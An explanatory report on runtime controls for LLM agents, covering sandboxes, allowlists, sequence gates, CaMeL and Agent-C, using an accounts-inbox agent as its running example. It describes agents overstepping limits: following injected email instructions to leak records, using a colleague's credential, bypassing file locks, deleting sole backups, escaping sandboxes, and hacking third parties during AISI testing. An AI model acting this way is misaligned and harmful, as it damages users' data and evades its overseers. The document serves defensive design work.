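# Dangerous action sequences, honeypots and human approval as runtime controls for LLM agents

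## How an LLM agent acts, what goes wrong, and where a control can step in

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until the task is complete. Each action is a tool call, a request to do something such as read a file, send an email or run a command. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and an agent that can change real systems can also damage them.

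A runtime control is a check that can stop an agent's tool call or raise an alarm about it while the agent works. A sequence gate allows or blocks a call based on the calls that came before it. A decoy is a resource with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. An approval gate pauses the agent until a person allows, refuses or edits what it proposes. Each of these controls causes false alarms, adds delay or takes up human attention. A firm can reduce these burdens by relying instead on simple limits, which are restrictions it sets before the agent starts, such as narrow permissions or a blocked network connection. There is disagreement about how much runtime controls add once those limits are in place.

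### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. Software outside the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The result is the prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call.
3. If the model has requested a call, the software runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
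4. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again. The cycle ends when it produces a message for the user and requests no further call.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, states, "The model never runs anything." Every action is therefore a written request before it takes effect, and the harness can inspect, hold or refuse that request.

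The same design creates a weakness because tool results go into the same prompt as the user's instructions. An email that the agent opens becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step, so whoever wrote the email has some influence over what the agent does.

Bolin notes that a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the user may see only the final message. The trace is a fuller record that lists the calls in order with their arguments and results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record agents' work, that even a correct final answer doesn't show whether the agent had good grounds for its tool calls.

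### An agent in the accounts inbox

Suppose a firm puts an agent in charge of its accounts inbox. The agent can read email, look up customer records, send replies, issue refunds and delete files. A customer writes that the firm has charged her twice. The agent reads the message, looks up her record, finds the duplicate payment, refunds it and replies.

The same tools allow three failures. First, an incoming email contains a hidden instruction that leads the agent to send customer records to an outside address. Second, a refund fails with a permission error, so the agent finds an administrator's key in an old message and uses it to issue the refund. Third, staff ask the agent to delete duplicate invoices, and it deletes a batch that holds the only copies.

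Much of this looks like normal work. In the leak, the agent reads an email, looks up records and sends a message, as it does when handling an honest complaint.

### Sources of harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent. The threat model covers four risks: prompt injection, overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and a misaligned model.

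Prompt injection explains the leak. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. The attacker needs no password or access to the model. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that a hijacked agent still has to act through its tools. Even if nobody notices the hidden text, the defender has a chance to block the tool call that sends the email with the records attached.

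Borrowing the key is an overeager action, a harmful step that the agent takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorised. Nobody attacked the firm, and staff wanted the refund to go through. Anthropic reports a similar case from its own incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured this kind of behaviour in three recent models. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user and write the tool results from there. When the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, depending on the model. The true propensity may be higher, because in some sessions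 the agent never came across the colleague's credential.

In 87 to 94 sessions out of 100, by contrast, agents got round a lock on a file they needed to edit. An agent could mistake a read-only error for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing protected files. Two of the models then stopped editing them completely, but the third, Kimi K3, still broke the rule in 13 sessions.

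In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. It treats a shared resource as a test copy or, as in the wrong deletion, misidentifies the batch. An observer can find this hard to distinguish from overeagerness. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, one of them an old-looking backup that held the only copy of live credentials. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup. The paper classes this as overeager because the request did not cover the file, though one could also call it a mistake about what the file was.

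In a set of paired scenarios from their experiments, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped its authorised scope when the prompt spelled that scope out, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios when the prompt did not. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, and agents have also caused damage outside experiments. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and a 2026 case in which another agent erased a company's production database and its backup.

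The least settled of these problems is a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but later incidents make the question harder to dismiss. In July 2026, models under test at the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The testers had given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, and they were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

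Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and identified two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. On this reading, the behaviour is closer to extreme overeagerness than to a private agenda. That distinction matters for predicting what a model will do next, though much less to the owner of a system it attacks.

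Users can also misuse the agent, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* counts both malice and carelessness as misuse. A clerk might tell the inbox agent to refund a friend, or paste in instructions without understanding them. Anthropic tested something like the second case when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine steps, told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. A control that compares each action with the user's request is unlikely to catch this, because the request includes the harmful step.

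### Where a control can act

The earliest point for a control is before the run, when the firm decides what the agent can reach. The firm can set these limits with allowlists, which name the permitted tools or destinations, and sandboxes, which isolate the agent from other systems.

The next point where a control can step in is before each call, when the harness holds the request while a rule, a second model or a person decides on it. Approval gates and sequence gates both operate here. Some sequence gates enforce a required order of steps, and others use taint, a label that follows untrusted or private data from call to call.

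A control can also act on a tool's result before the model reads it. In the reviewer that Anthropic describes, one classifier judges proposed actions, while a separate probe scans what tools return and adds a warning to anything that resembles a prompt injection. Honeytokens, which are decoy data such as fake passwords, can raise an alarm when the agent reads them or later tries to use them.

Finally, someone can examine the trace after the fact. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested work this way, so an analyst learns of the hijacks they catch only afterwards. Even then, the trace may not reveal the harm. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

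A control's timing determines what it can achieve. Prevention stops the harmful action, detection alerts the firm to it, and limiting caps the damage if it happens. For the leak, prevention means blocking the outgoing email. Detection means learning that the email has gone, when a stranger already has the records. Limiting might mean letting the agent look up only one customer per message, so that a successful attack exposes one record instead of the whole list. Late detection is more useful after the wrong deletion, because the firm can restore the data if it has backups.

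An alarm that also halts the run partly limits what the agent can do. On 28 July, security monitoring at AISI, the UK institute whose tests Axios reported, flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related evaluations. By then the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

After a control blocks an unsafe action, the agent carries on and may find another unsafe route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which a control blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated the study, but its result is a reason to judge a control by whole tasks as well as by individual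 calls.

### False alarms and misses when harm is rare

Any control that judges actions has a false positive rate, the share of harmless actions or runs it flags or blocks, and a miss rate (or false negative rate), the share of harmful ones it lets through. The reviewer in Anthropic's account blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

A control that misses fewer dangerous actions usually blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's reviewer begins with a fast filter, which on its own missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. A slower second check removed most of the false blocks but let more dangerous actions through.

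Neither rate shows how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how common harm is. Suppose the inbox agent completes 10,000 runs, and a control has a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%:

| Harmful runs in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |

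The control is equally accurate in every row. If *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, harmless runs make up most of the sum, so catching every harmful run would barely help. With 10 harmful runs in 10,000, a control that caught all 10 would still raise ten false alarms for each true one.

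Axelsson (1999) made this argument before LLM agents existed, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson believed that if too many alarms were false, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them all.

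For agents, the share of alerts that are false depends heavily on the assumed rate of harm. *StepShield*, a 2026 comparison of detectors for rogue agents, includes a model-based judge that caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. In the test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, a rate *StepShield* treats as realistic, and about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. If only 1 run in 100 were rogue, about 15% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates. Abbasi and colleagues assumed that attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, and one of their detectors produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the mixed test sets of earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, which makes alerts look far more trustworthy than they would be in an ordinary office.

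Security teams respond to false alarms by adding exceptions to their rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. Each exception is sensible on its own but narrows what the rule can catch, so false alarms eventually lead to some missed attacks.

It also matters whether a rate is per call or per run. At 0.4% per call, an agent that makes 100 checked calls in a run has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. The disruption depends on how blocks are handled. Anthropic's reviewer returns the refusal to the agent, which can try a safer approach, and involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, so a false block usually leads to one retry. If every alarm went to a member of the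 accounts team instead, the same rate could take up much of their day.

### Four recommendations for the firm

Some people would limit the agent's powers in advance, granting it only the tools, records and destinations that the inbox work requires and letting it run freely within them. Supporters of sequence gates want the firm to judge each call by what preceded it, and to stop customer records from leaving after the agent has read a stranger's email. Supporters of decoys would plant fake records and keys that no legitimate task touches, and treat any contact with them as a sign of trouble. Supporters of approval gates want a person to sign off before the agent issues refunds, deletes anything or sends records out, despite the risk of approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive as they answer many requests.

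## The case for limiting the agent's powers in advance

The case for simple limits starts from doubt that anyone can reliably stop prompt injection. Tool results share a prompt with the user's instructions, and a language model has no built-in way to keep the two apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully fix this. David C advises them to assume that an attacker can confuse the model, and to restrict the system's actions with safeguards that don't rely on a model.

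A limit on an agent's powers blocks a forbidden action whatever caused it, while a detector has to recognise an attack before it can stop it. If the inbox agent can send email only to addresses in the firm's customer records, a hidden instruction to send those records to a stranger fails. The limit works equally well against an overeager agent or an honest mistake. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's injected text can make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

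Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is suspicious of products that promise to detect it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he calls a 95% catch rate a failing grade in web security. Attackers choose their wording and can keep trying until something gets through.

Detection has improved since then. Willison's collected notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describe a 72-scenario evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, covering models available in July 2026. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automated reviewer. Willison still prefers to keep dangerous tools and data out of an agent's reach, because a malicious step can look like a routine part of the job. A block on outgoing data also applies to attacks outside those scenarios, including ones nobody has thought to test.

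Limits are also easier to check, because an auditor can read the list of tools and permissions before the agent starts and work out the worst it could do with them. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) tested permission rules that software applies in a fixed order. The rules gave the expected answer in all ten test cases across five routes by which a call could arrive. This test shows that the rules work as written, but someone still has to decide whether they are the right rules.

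Limits block some legitimate work. Because a fixed rule blocks the same calls every time, the firm can find most of these cases in testing and adjust the rule before the agent goes live.

### How each limit works

The inbox agent's allowlist might name four tools, which read a message, look up a customer, send a reply and issue a refund. The harness would refuse calls to any other tool, including a web browser or a general command line.

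The entries need to be narrow, because a single general-purpose tool can let the agent bypass the list's other limits. Willison describes how Google's Antigravity coding tool refused to open protected files through its file-reading tools, but the agent worked out that it could read them through the command line. Yu likewise warns that two tools can have the same effect but be subject to different checks.

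Allowlists also go out of date. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that an incomplete or outdated allowlist can leave an agent with unintended access. A supplier may also change a tool after the firm approves it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an update that gives a read-only connector write access, and recommends keeping new functions switched off until someone reviews them.

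Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task requires. The inbox agent could have read-only access to customer records and permission to refund past payments, but not to change the payment system's settings. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task, so that a stolen credential soon becomes useless.

Narrow permissions could have prevented the wrong deletion. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. With the third setting, the inbox agent could list the duplicate invoices and leave staff to delete them. The agent might still damage a file by overwriting it, so files with no other copy are safer in a read-only folder.

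The six agencies describe how broad permissions make a small breach worse. In their hypothetical example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

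**Sandboxes and network limits.** The operating system or a virtual machine usually enforces a sandbox, so the restrictions apply to any program the agent starts as well as to the tools on the agent's list. The inbox agent's sandbox might contain one folder of invoices and allow connections only to the mail, customer and payment systems.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's guide from the security company Sophos, notes that most agent harnesses offer some kind of sandbox but often leave it switched off by default. Agents have also escaped from sandboxes, in some cases because they could not finish a task inside. Even a secure sandbox offers no protection when the agent misuses a tool it needs for its work. The inbox agent must reach the mail server, and it can leak a customer list through that server as easily as it can send a legitimate reply.

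**Rate and spending caps.** A cap limits the total damage when some harmful calls succeed. Suppose the payment system refuses any refund above £100 and caps the agent's total refunds at £1,000 a day. If an attacker gains complete control of the agent, the firm loses at most £1,000 a day through refunds. A limit on record lookups would slow the theft of customer data. OpenAI advises placing such limits as close as possible to the system they protect, so the payment system should enforce the refund cap.

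Caps also help when there is no attacker. The six agencies describe agents that repeatedly revise their plans and pass unclear tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. A cap on the number of calls would stop the loop.

An agent can use a service without seeing the password or key for it. McKerchar describes an arrangement in which the agent calls a tool by name and a separate program fetches the credential, contacts the service and returns only the result. But if the agent can choose the web address, an attacker may be able to get the credential sent to a different one. McKerchar therefore recommends "sealed" tools for the most sensitive services, where the separate program writes the whole request apart from a few fixed fields that the agent fills in.

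A sealed refund tool would have stopped the inbox agent from using the administrator's key. The tool might accept a payment number and an amount but have no field for a credential. The firm would still need to remove old keys from its mailbox, in case the agent had another tool that accepted them. Someone also has to define and maintain each sealed tool, and the agent cannot improvise when a customer asks for something unusual.

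### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

Some powers are much more dangerous together than alone. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. The inbox agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up customer records and sends replies.

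Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's and would include refunds and deletions. An agent that needs all three properties should not work without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

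Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and the same choices are open to the firm:

| Property removed | Limit on the inbox agent | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read mail only from trusted senders | Staff handle complaints from everyone else |
| Private data | Work without customer records | The agent cannot check a disputed charge |
| External action | Send mail only to trusted recipients, and issue no refunds | Staff send the other replies and issue refunds |

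An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open internet with no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

Willison thinks the outbound channel is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting disables tools that an attacker could use to extract data and restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI does not think most users need it. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the setting significantly reduces what ChatGPT can do and quotes OpenAI's warning that data may still leak through connected apps or newly discovered techniques.

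David C highlights another approach, in which an agent that reads someone's message temporarily has only that person's privileges. If the inbox agent opened an email from a customer, it could look up only that customer's record. It would still have all three parts of the trifecta, but an attacker writing as a customer could obtain only their own data. The firm would have to verify who sent each message, because a forged address would give access to someone else's record.

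These rules mainly address prompt injection. Meta says the Rule of Two is not enough to protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. The wrong deletion followed a request from staff and involved no stranger's email, so the firm would still need to restrict deletion separately.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

A more ambitious design allows the agent to use untrusted content without letting that content choose its actions. Willison proposed an early version, the Dual LLM pattern, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted material. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its main parts. For a request to resolve a billing complaint, they would work roughly as follows:

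1. The planning model reads the request from staff but not the customer's email. It writes a short program to find the payment number in the email, look up the payment, refund any duplicate and reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the payment number, a second model reads the email and extracts it. This model has no tools, so hidden instructions cannot make it send or delete anything.
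4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the firm's policy and allows or refuses the call.

A hidden instruction to send out the customer list cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees it. The email can still supply false information. An attacker might give the wrong payment number or, if the program has several branches, persuade the second model to report something that leads to the wrong branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the latter attack "branch steering". The labels address part of this problem by stopping private data from reaching people not allowed to read it.

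The design works poorly when the agent's actions depend on something it has not yet read. A planner can prepare for a billing complaint, but it cannot write a complete program for "deal with whatever this email asks". Foerster and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other events it could not see. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard set of computer tasks.

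*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how CaMeL affects task success in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models tested on a set of professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average.

On a separate set of prompt injection tests, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For the strongest models, these results show a clear loss of usefulness and little measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every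 frontier model tested in a large exercise, so these tests probably understate CaMeL's benefit.

They also found that the original design lets one agent copy text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as a trusted request. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and no attack in the tests succeeded against it.

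CaMeL remains mostly a research design. McKerchar wrote in May 2026 that no mainstream agent harness had adopted it or the Dual LLM pattern. That month, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced a related system, FIDES, as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. FIDES also labels data and can use a second model without tools. It blocks tool calls based on what the agent has already read, so it is partly a sequence gate.

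### Containment at Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products shows how ordinary limits have worked in practice. The company uses three forms of isolation:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session, with no access to the user's computer |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading and the workspace for writing, with no network access by default |
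| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen to share |

The choice depends partly on the user. Anthropic expects developers to understand most of the commands Claude Code proposes, so they can approve exceptions to its limits. Cowork is for office workers who may not understand such commands, and Anthropic argues that they need a boundary that is always on. Staff using the accounts inbox are probably closer to those office workers.

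Claude Code originally asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network, and users soon developed approval fatigue. Anthropic then added the sandbox and let the agent work mostly without interruption inside it, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. This shows that limits set in advance can replace many individual decisions, but the figure measures convenience more than safety because it doesn't count the harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

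The phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs is a stronger argument for limits, because the harmful step was part of the user's own request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented the leak. A file boundary could have stopped the agent from reading the credentials, and a network rule could have blocked the upload whatever the user intended.

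Network rules can fail too. In a case Willison reported in January 2026, hidden instructions in a file led Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox operated as designed, and Cowork's allowlist permitted the connection because the product needs Anthropic's service to work.

Anthropic used to treat the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that destination, including file uploads to other people's accounts. To fix the problem, it added a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. The inbox agent needs a similar restriction, because permission to use the mail server would otherwise let it email anyone.

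A network filter that Anthropic had built itself failed, while the established sandboxing software held. The company advises others to be wary of custom components. It also found that isolation can hinder monitoring, because customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but this is slower than watching the agent live.

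### The powers an agent needs

The main objection to relying on limits is that a useful agent needs some of the powers it can misuse. The inbox agent has to issue refunds, and a £100 cap allows the same refund whether the firm charged the customer twice or the customer invented the second charge. The firm could lower the cap or remove the refund tool, but the agent would then do less of the work staff wanted from it.

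OpenAI gives an example of an agent that attempts the wrong action while staying within all its technical limits. The agent processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

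One response is to give agents less important work. The six agencies recommend using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out the accounts inbox as the firm designed it. McKerchar warns that trial projects fail when agents are too constrained to be useful. According to The Record's report on David C's article, the person who suggested lowering an agent's privileges to match each sender's acknowledged that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". If the firm wants the agent to issue refunds, it must either accept some bad ones, up to the cap, or find a way to judge each refund when the agent proposes it.

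## The case for judging each action by what came before it

The inbox agent has to look up customer records and send email. Each step in the leak is ordinary, and the harm comes from the order of the steps and the data that ends up in the email. A fixed limit can remove or narrow one of the agent's powers, but it applies regardless of what the agent has just done. A sequence gate lets the agent keep both powers and restricts how it combines them.

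In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends its contents to an outside location. A rule that judged each call separately could approve both steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded attacks of this kind from two test sets, AgentDojo and STAC.

A sequence gate can also apply least privilege more precisely. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider argues that permissions can come closer to the minimum access a task needs if they depend on the program's state. For example, the inbox agent might be allowed to email anyone until it reads a customer's record, and only that customer afterwards.

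Sequence gates can also catch missing steps. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), a gate blocks a refund because the agent has not verified the return receipt. To prevent the wrong deletion, the firm could require the agent to find a second copy of each invoice before deleting one. The agent could still remove real duplicates, which a ban on deletion would prevent.

### From one call to the whole trace

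Some tools judge each call on its own. In May 2026 CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, described Prempti, an experimental tool that intercepts a coding agent's calls before they run. One of its rules blocks commands that feed downloaded content straight into a command interpreter. The rule needs no history because such commands are always risky. An email to an outside address, however, may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent has already read.

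To state a rule about history, the firm needs a definition of a trace. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, uses

τ = ⟨c₀, …, cₙ₋₁⟩, where each call cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i).

Here τ is the trace, and the call at position i has tool name nᵢ, arguments aᵢ and result rᵢ. A single-call rule depends only on the name and arguments of the proposed call. A policy over traces also depends on τ, so it can allow an email at one point in a run and block an identical email later.

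Some simple limits are technically policies over traces. A daily cap on refunds, for example, depends on the refunds the agent has already issued. *Agents as Software* describes a similar check for a shopping agent, in which the monitor adds up purchases to keep the agent within the user's budget.

### The inbox rule as a state machine

A gate rarely needs to reread the whole trace, because it can keep a short summary of the earlier actions that affect its decision. Schneider illustrates this with a two-state machine that stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in a "no file read" state, where the program may do anything. The first file read moves the machine to a second state, where the program may do anything except send.

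For the inbox agent, the summary has to cover private data and untrusted text. The machine begins in the first row of this table, and each read can move it to another row:

| Read so far | After reading an outsider's message | After looking up a customer | If the agent proposes an outbound email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private data or untrusted text | Untrusted text only | Private data only | Allow |
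| Untrusted text only | No change | Both | Allow |
| Private data only | Both | No change | Allow |
| Both | No change | No change | Block, or refer to a person |

In the leak, the attacker's email moves the machine to "untrusted text only", and the record lookup moves it to "both". The gate then blocks the outgoing email that contains the records, without having to detect the hidden instruction or inspect the email's wording.

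The third row is a deliberate gap in the rule. Staff can ask the agent to look up a record and email it out, as long as the agent has read nothing from a stranger. The rule therefore defends against prompt injection but leaves misuse by staff to other controls. Schneider's stricter machine would also block those emails.

Engineers can write the same rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order:

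G( *send* → ¬( O *private* ∧ O *untrusted* ) )

The word *send* is true of a call that sends data outside the firm. The words *private* and *untrusted* are true of calls that return customer data and outsiders' text. The symbols mean:

- G, "always": the statement in brackets holds at every call in the trace.
- →, "if … then": the condition on the right applies only when the call is a send.
- ¬, "not".
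- O, "once": the statement is true of this call or of some earlier one.
- ∧, "and": both parts are true.

In words, whenever the agent sends something out, it must not already have read both private data and untrusted text. A live gate cannot inspect calls that have not happened yet, so it looks for a violation at each new call instead:

*send* ∧ O *private* ∧ O *untrusted*

The gate stops the proposed call if this condition is true of it. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) rewrites its "always" rules in this way. It also expresses each policy in a second language that an outside auditor can run on stored traces, and the two versions gave the same verdicts on all 720 test traces. Practical rules tend to be small. *Agentproof* (2026) examined 15 agent safety policies and found that simple state machines could check all of them.

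The difficulty appears when an honest customer complains that the firm has charged her twice:

1. The agent reads her email, which is untrusted text.
2. It looks up her record, so the machine moves to "both".
3. It refunds the duplicate payment, which the gate allows because a refund is not an outbound email.
4. It proposes a reply to her, and the gate blocks it.

As written, the rule would stop the agent from answering almost any complaint that required a lookup. The firm could change it to allow an email when every record the agent has read belongs to the recipient. This would allow the reply to the customer and still block the email to the attacker.

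The refined rule also produces false alarms. If the agent handled two complaints in one session, it would have both customers' records in its history, and the gate would block the second reply even if that reply contained nothing about the first customer. Starting a new session for each message would solve that problem, but the rule would still need an exception for a customer who asked the firm to copy in her accountant.

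Some harmful runs contain the same kinds of call as harmless ones. A clerk who tells the agent to refund a friend leaves much the same trace as an honest refund. Hossain and colleagues found this limit when they used AgentHarm, a test set whose paired harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a control misses harm or raises false alarms. NEXUS scored 0.591 on AgentHarm and 0.949 on the synthetic cases its developers built.

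### Rules about order

The state machine keeps track of the agent's reads, but many business rules concern steps the agent must take. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agent skills, uses three patterns from older work on checking software: precedence (one event must come before another), response (one must follow another) and absence (an event must never happen). Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, provide a fuller language in their system, Agent-C. Its main predicates could express these rules for the inbox:

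| Predicate | Meaning | Inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | If the agent calls tool P, it must already have called tool P′ | Look up the payment before refunding it |
| After | If the agent calls P, it must call P′ later | Notify the customer after issuing a refund |
| Forall | Every call to P must satisfy a condition | Every refund is £100 or less |
| Exists | At least one call to P must satisfy a condition | The run records a case number |

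Each predicate also has conditions on the arguments. Agent-C translates Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) into

∀t: ( Tₜ = P ∧ φ₁ ) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: ( Tₜ′ = P′ ∧ φ₂ ).

Tₜ is the tool the agent calls at position t. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is some" and ⇒ means "implies". The formula requires every call to P that meets condition φ₁ to come after a call to P′ that meets condition φ₂.

A rule's conditions matter as much as the sequence of actions it requires. In a shop example, Agent-C lets an agent open an order only after it has looked up the user by email, and only if the lookup succeeded and the order belongs to that user. Without the last condition, an attacker could give their own email and then ask for someone else's order. Agent-C can also check facts that are missing from the trace, such as the payment method in the shop's database.

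Agent-C applies the policy while the model is writing a tool call:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and turns the trace and policy into a logical formula.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether formulas can be true, looks for some continuation of the run that would satisfy the policy.
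4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can resume generating from an earlier point in the text. Closed models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt them again. After too many failures, it records an error that the model can read on its next attempt.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the policy, it will still comply after any tool call Agent-C returns. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, and it cannot show that the firm wrote the right policy.

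They tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, along with 17 adversarial tasks in each setting. The shop results were:

| Model | Control | Followed policy | Completed task within policy | Caused harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard, a model-based judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
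| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
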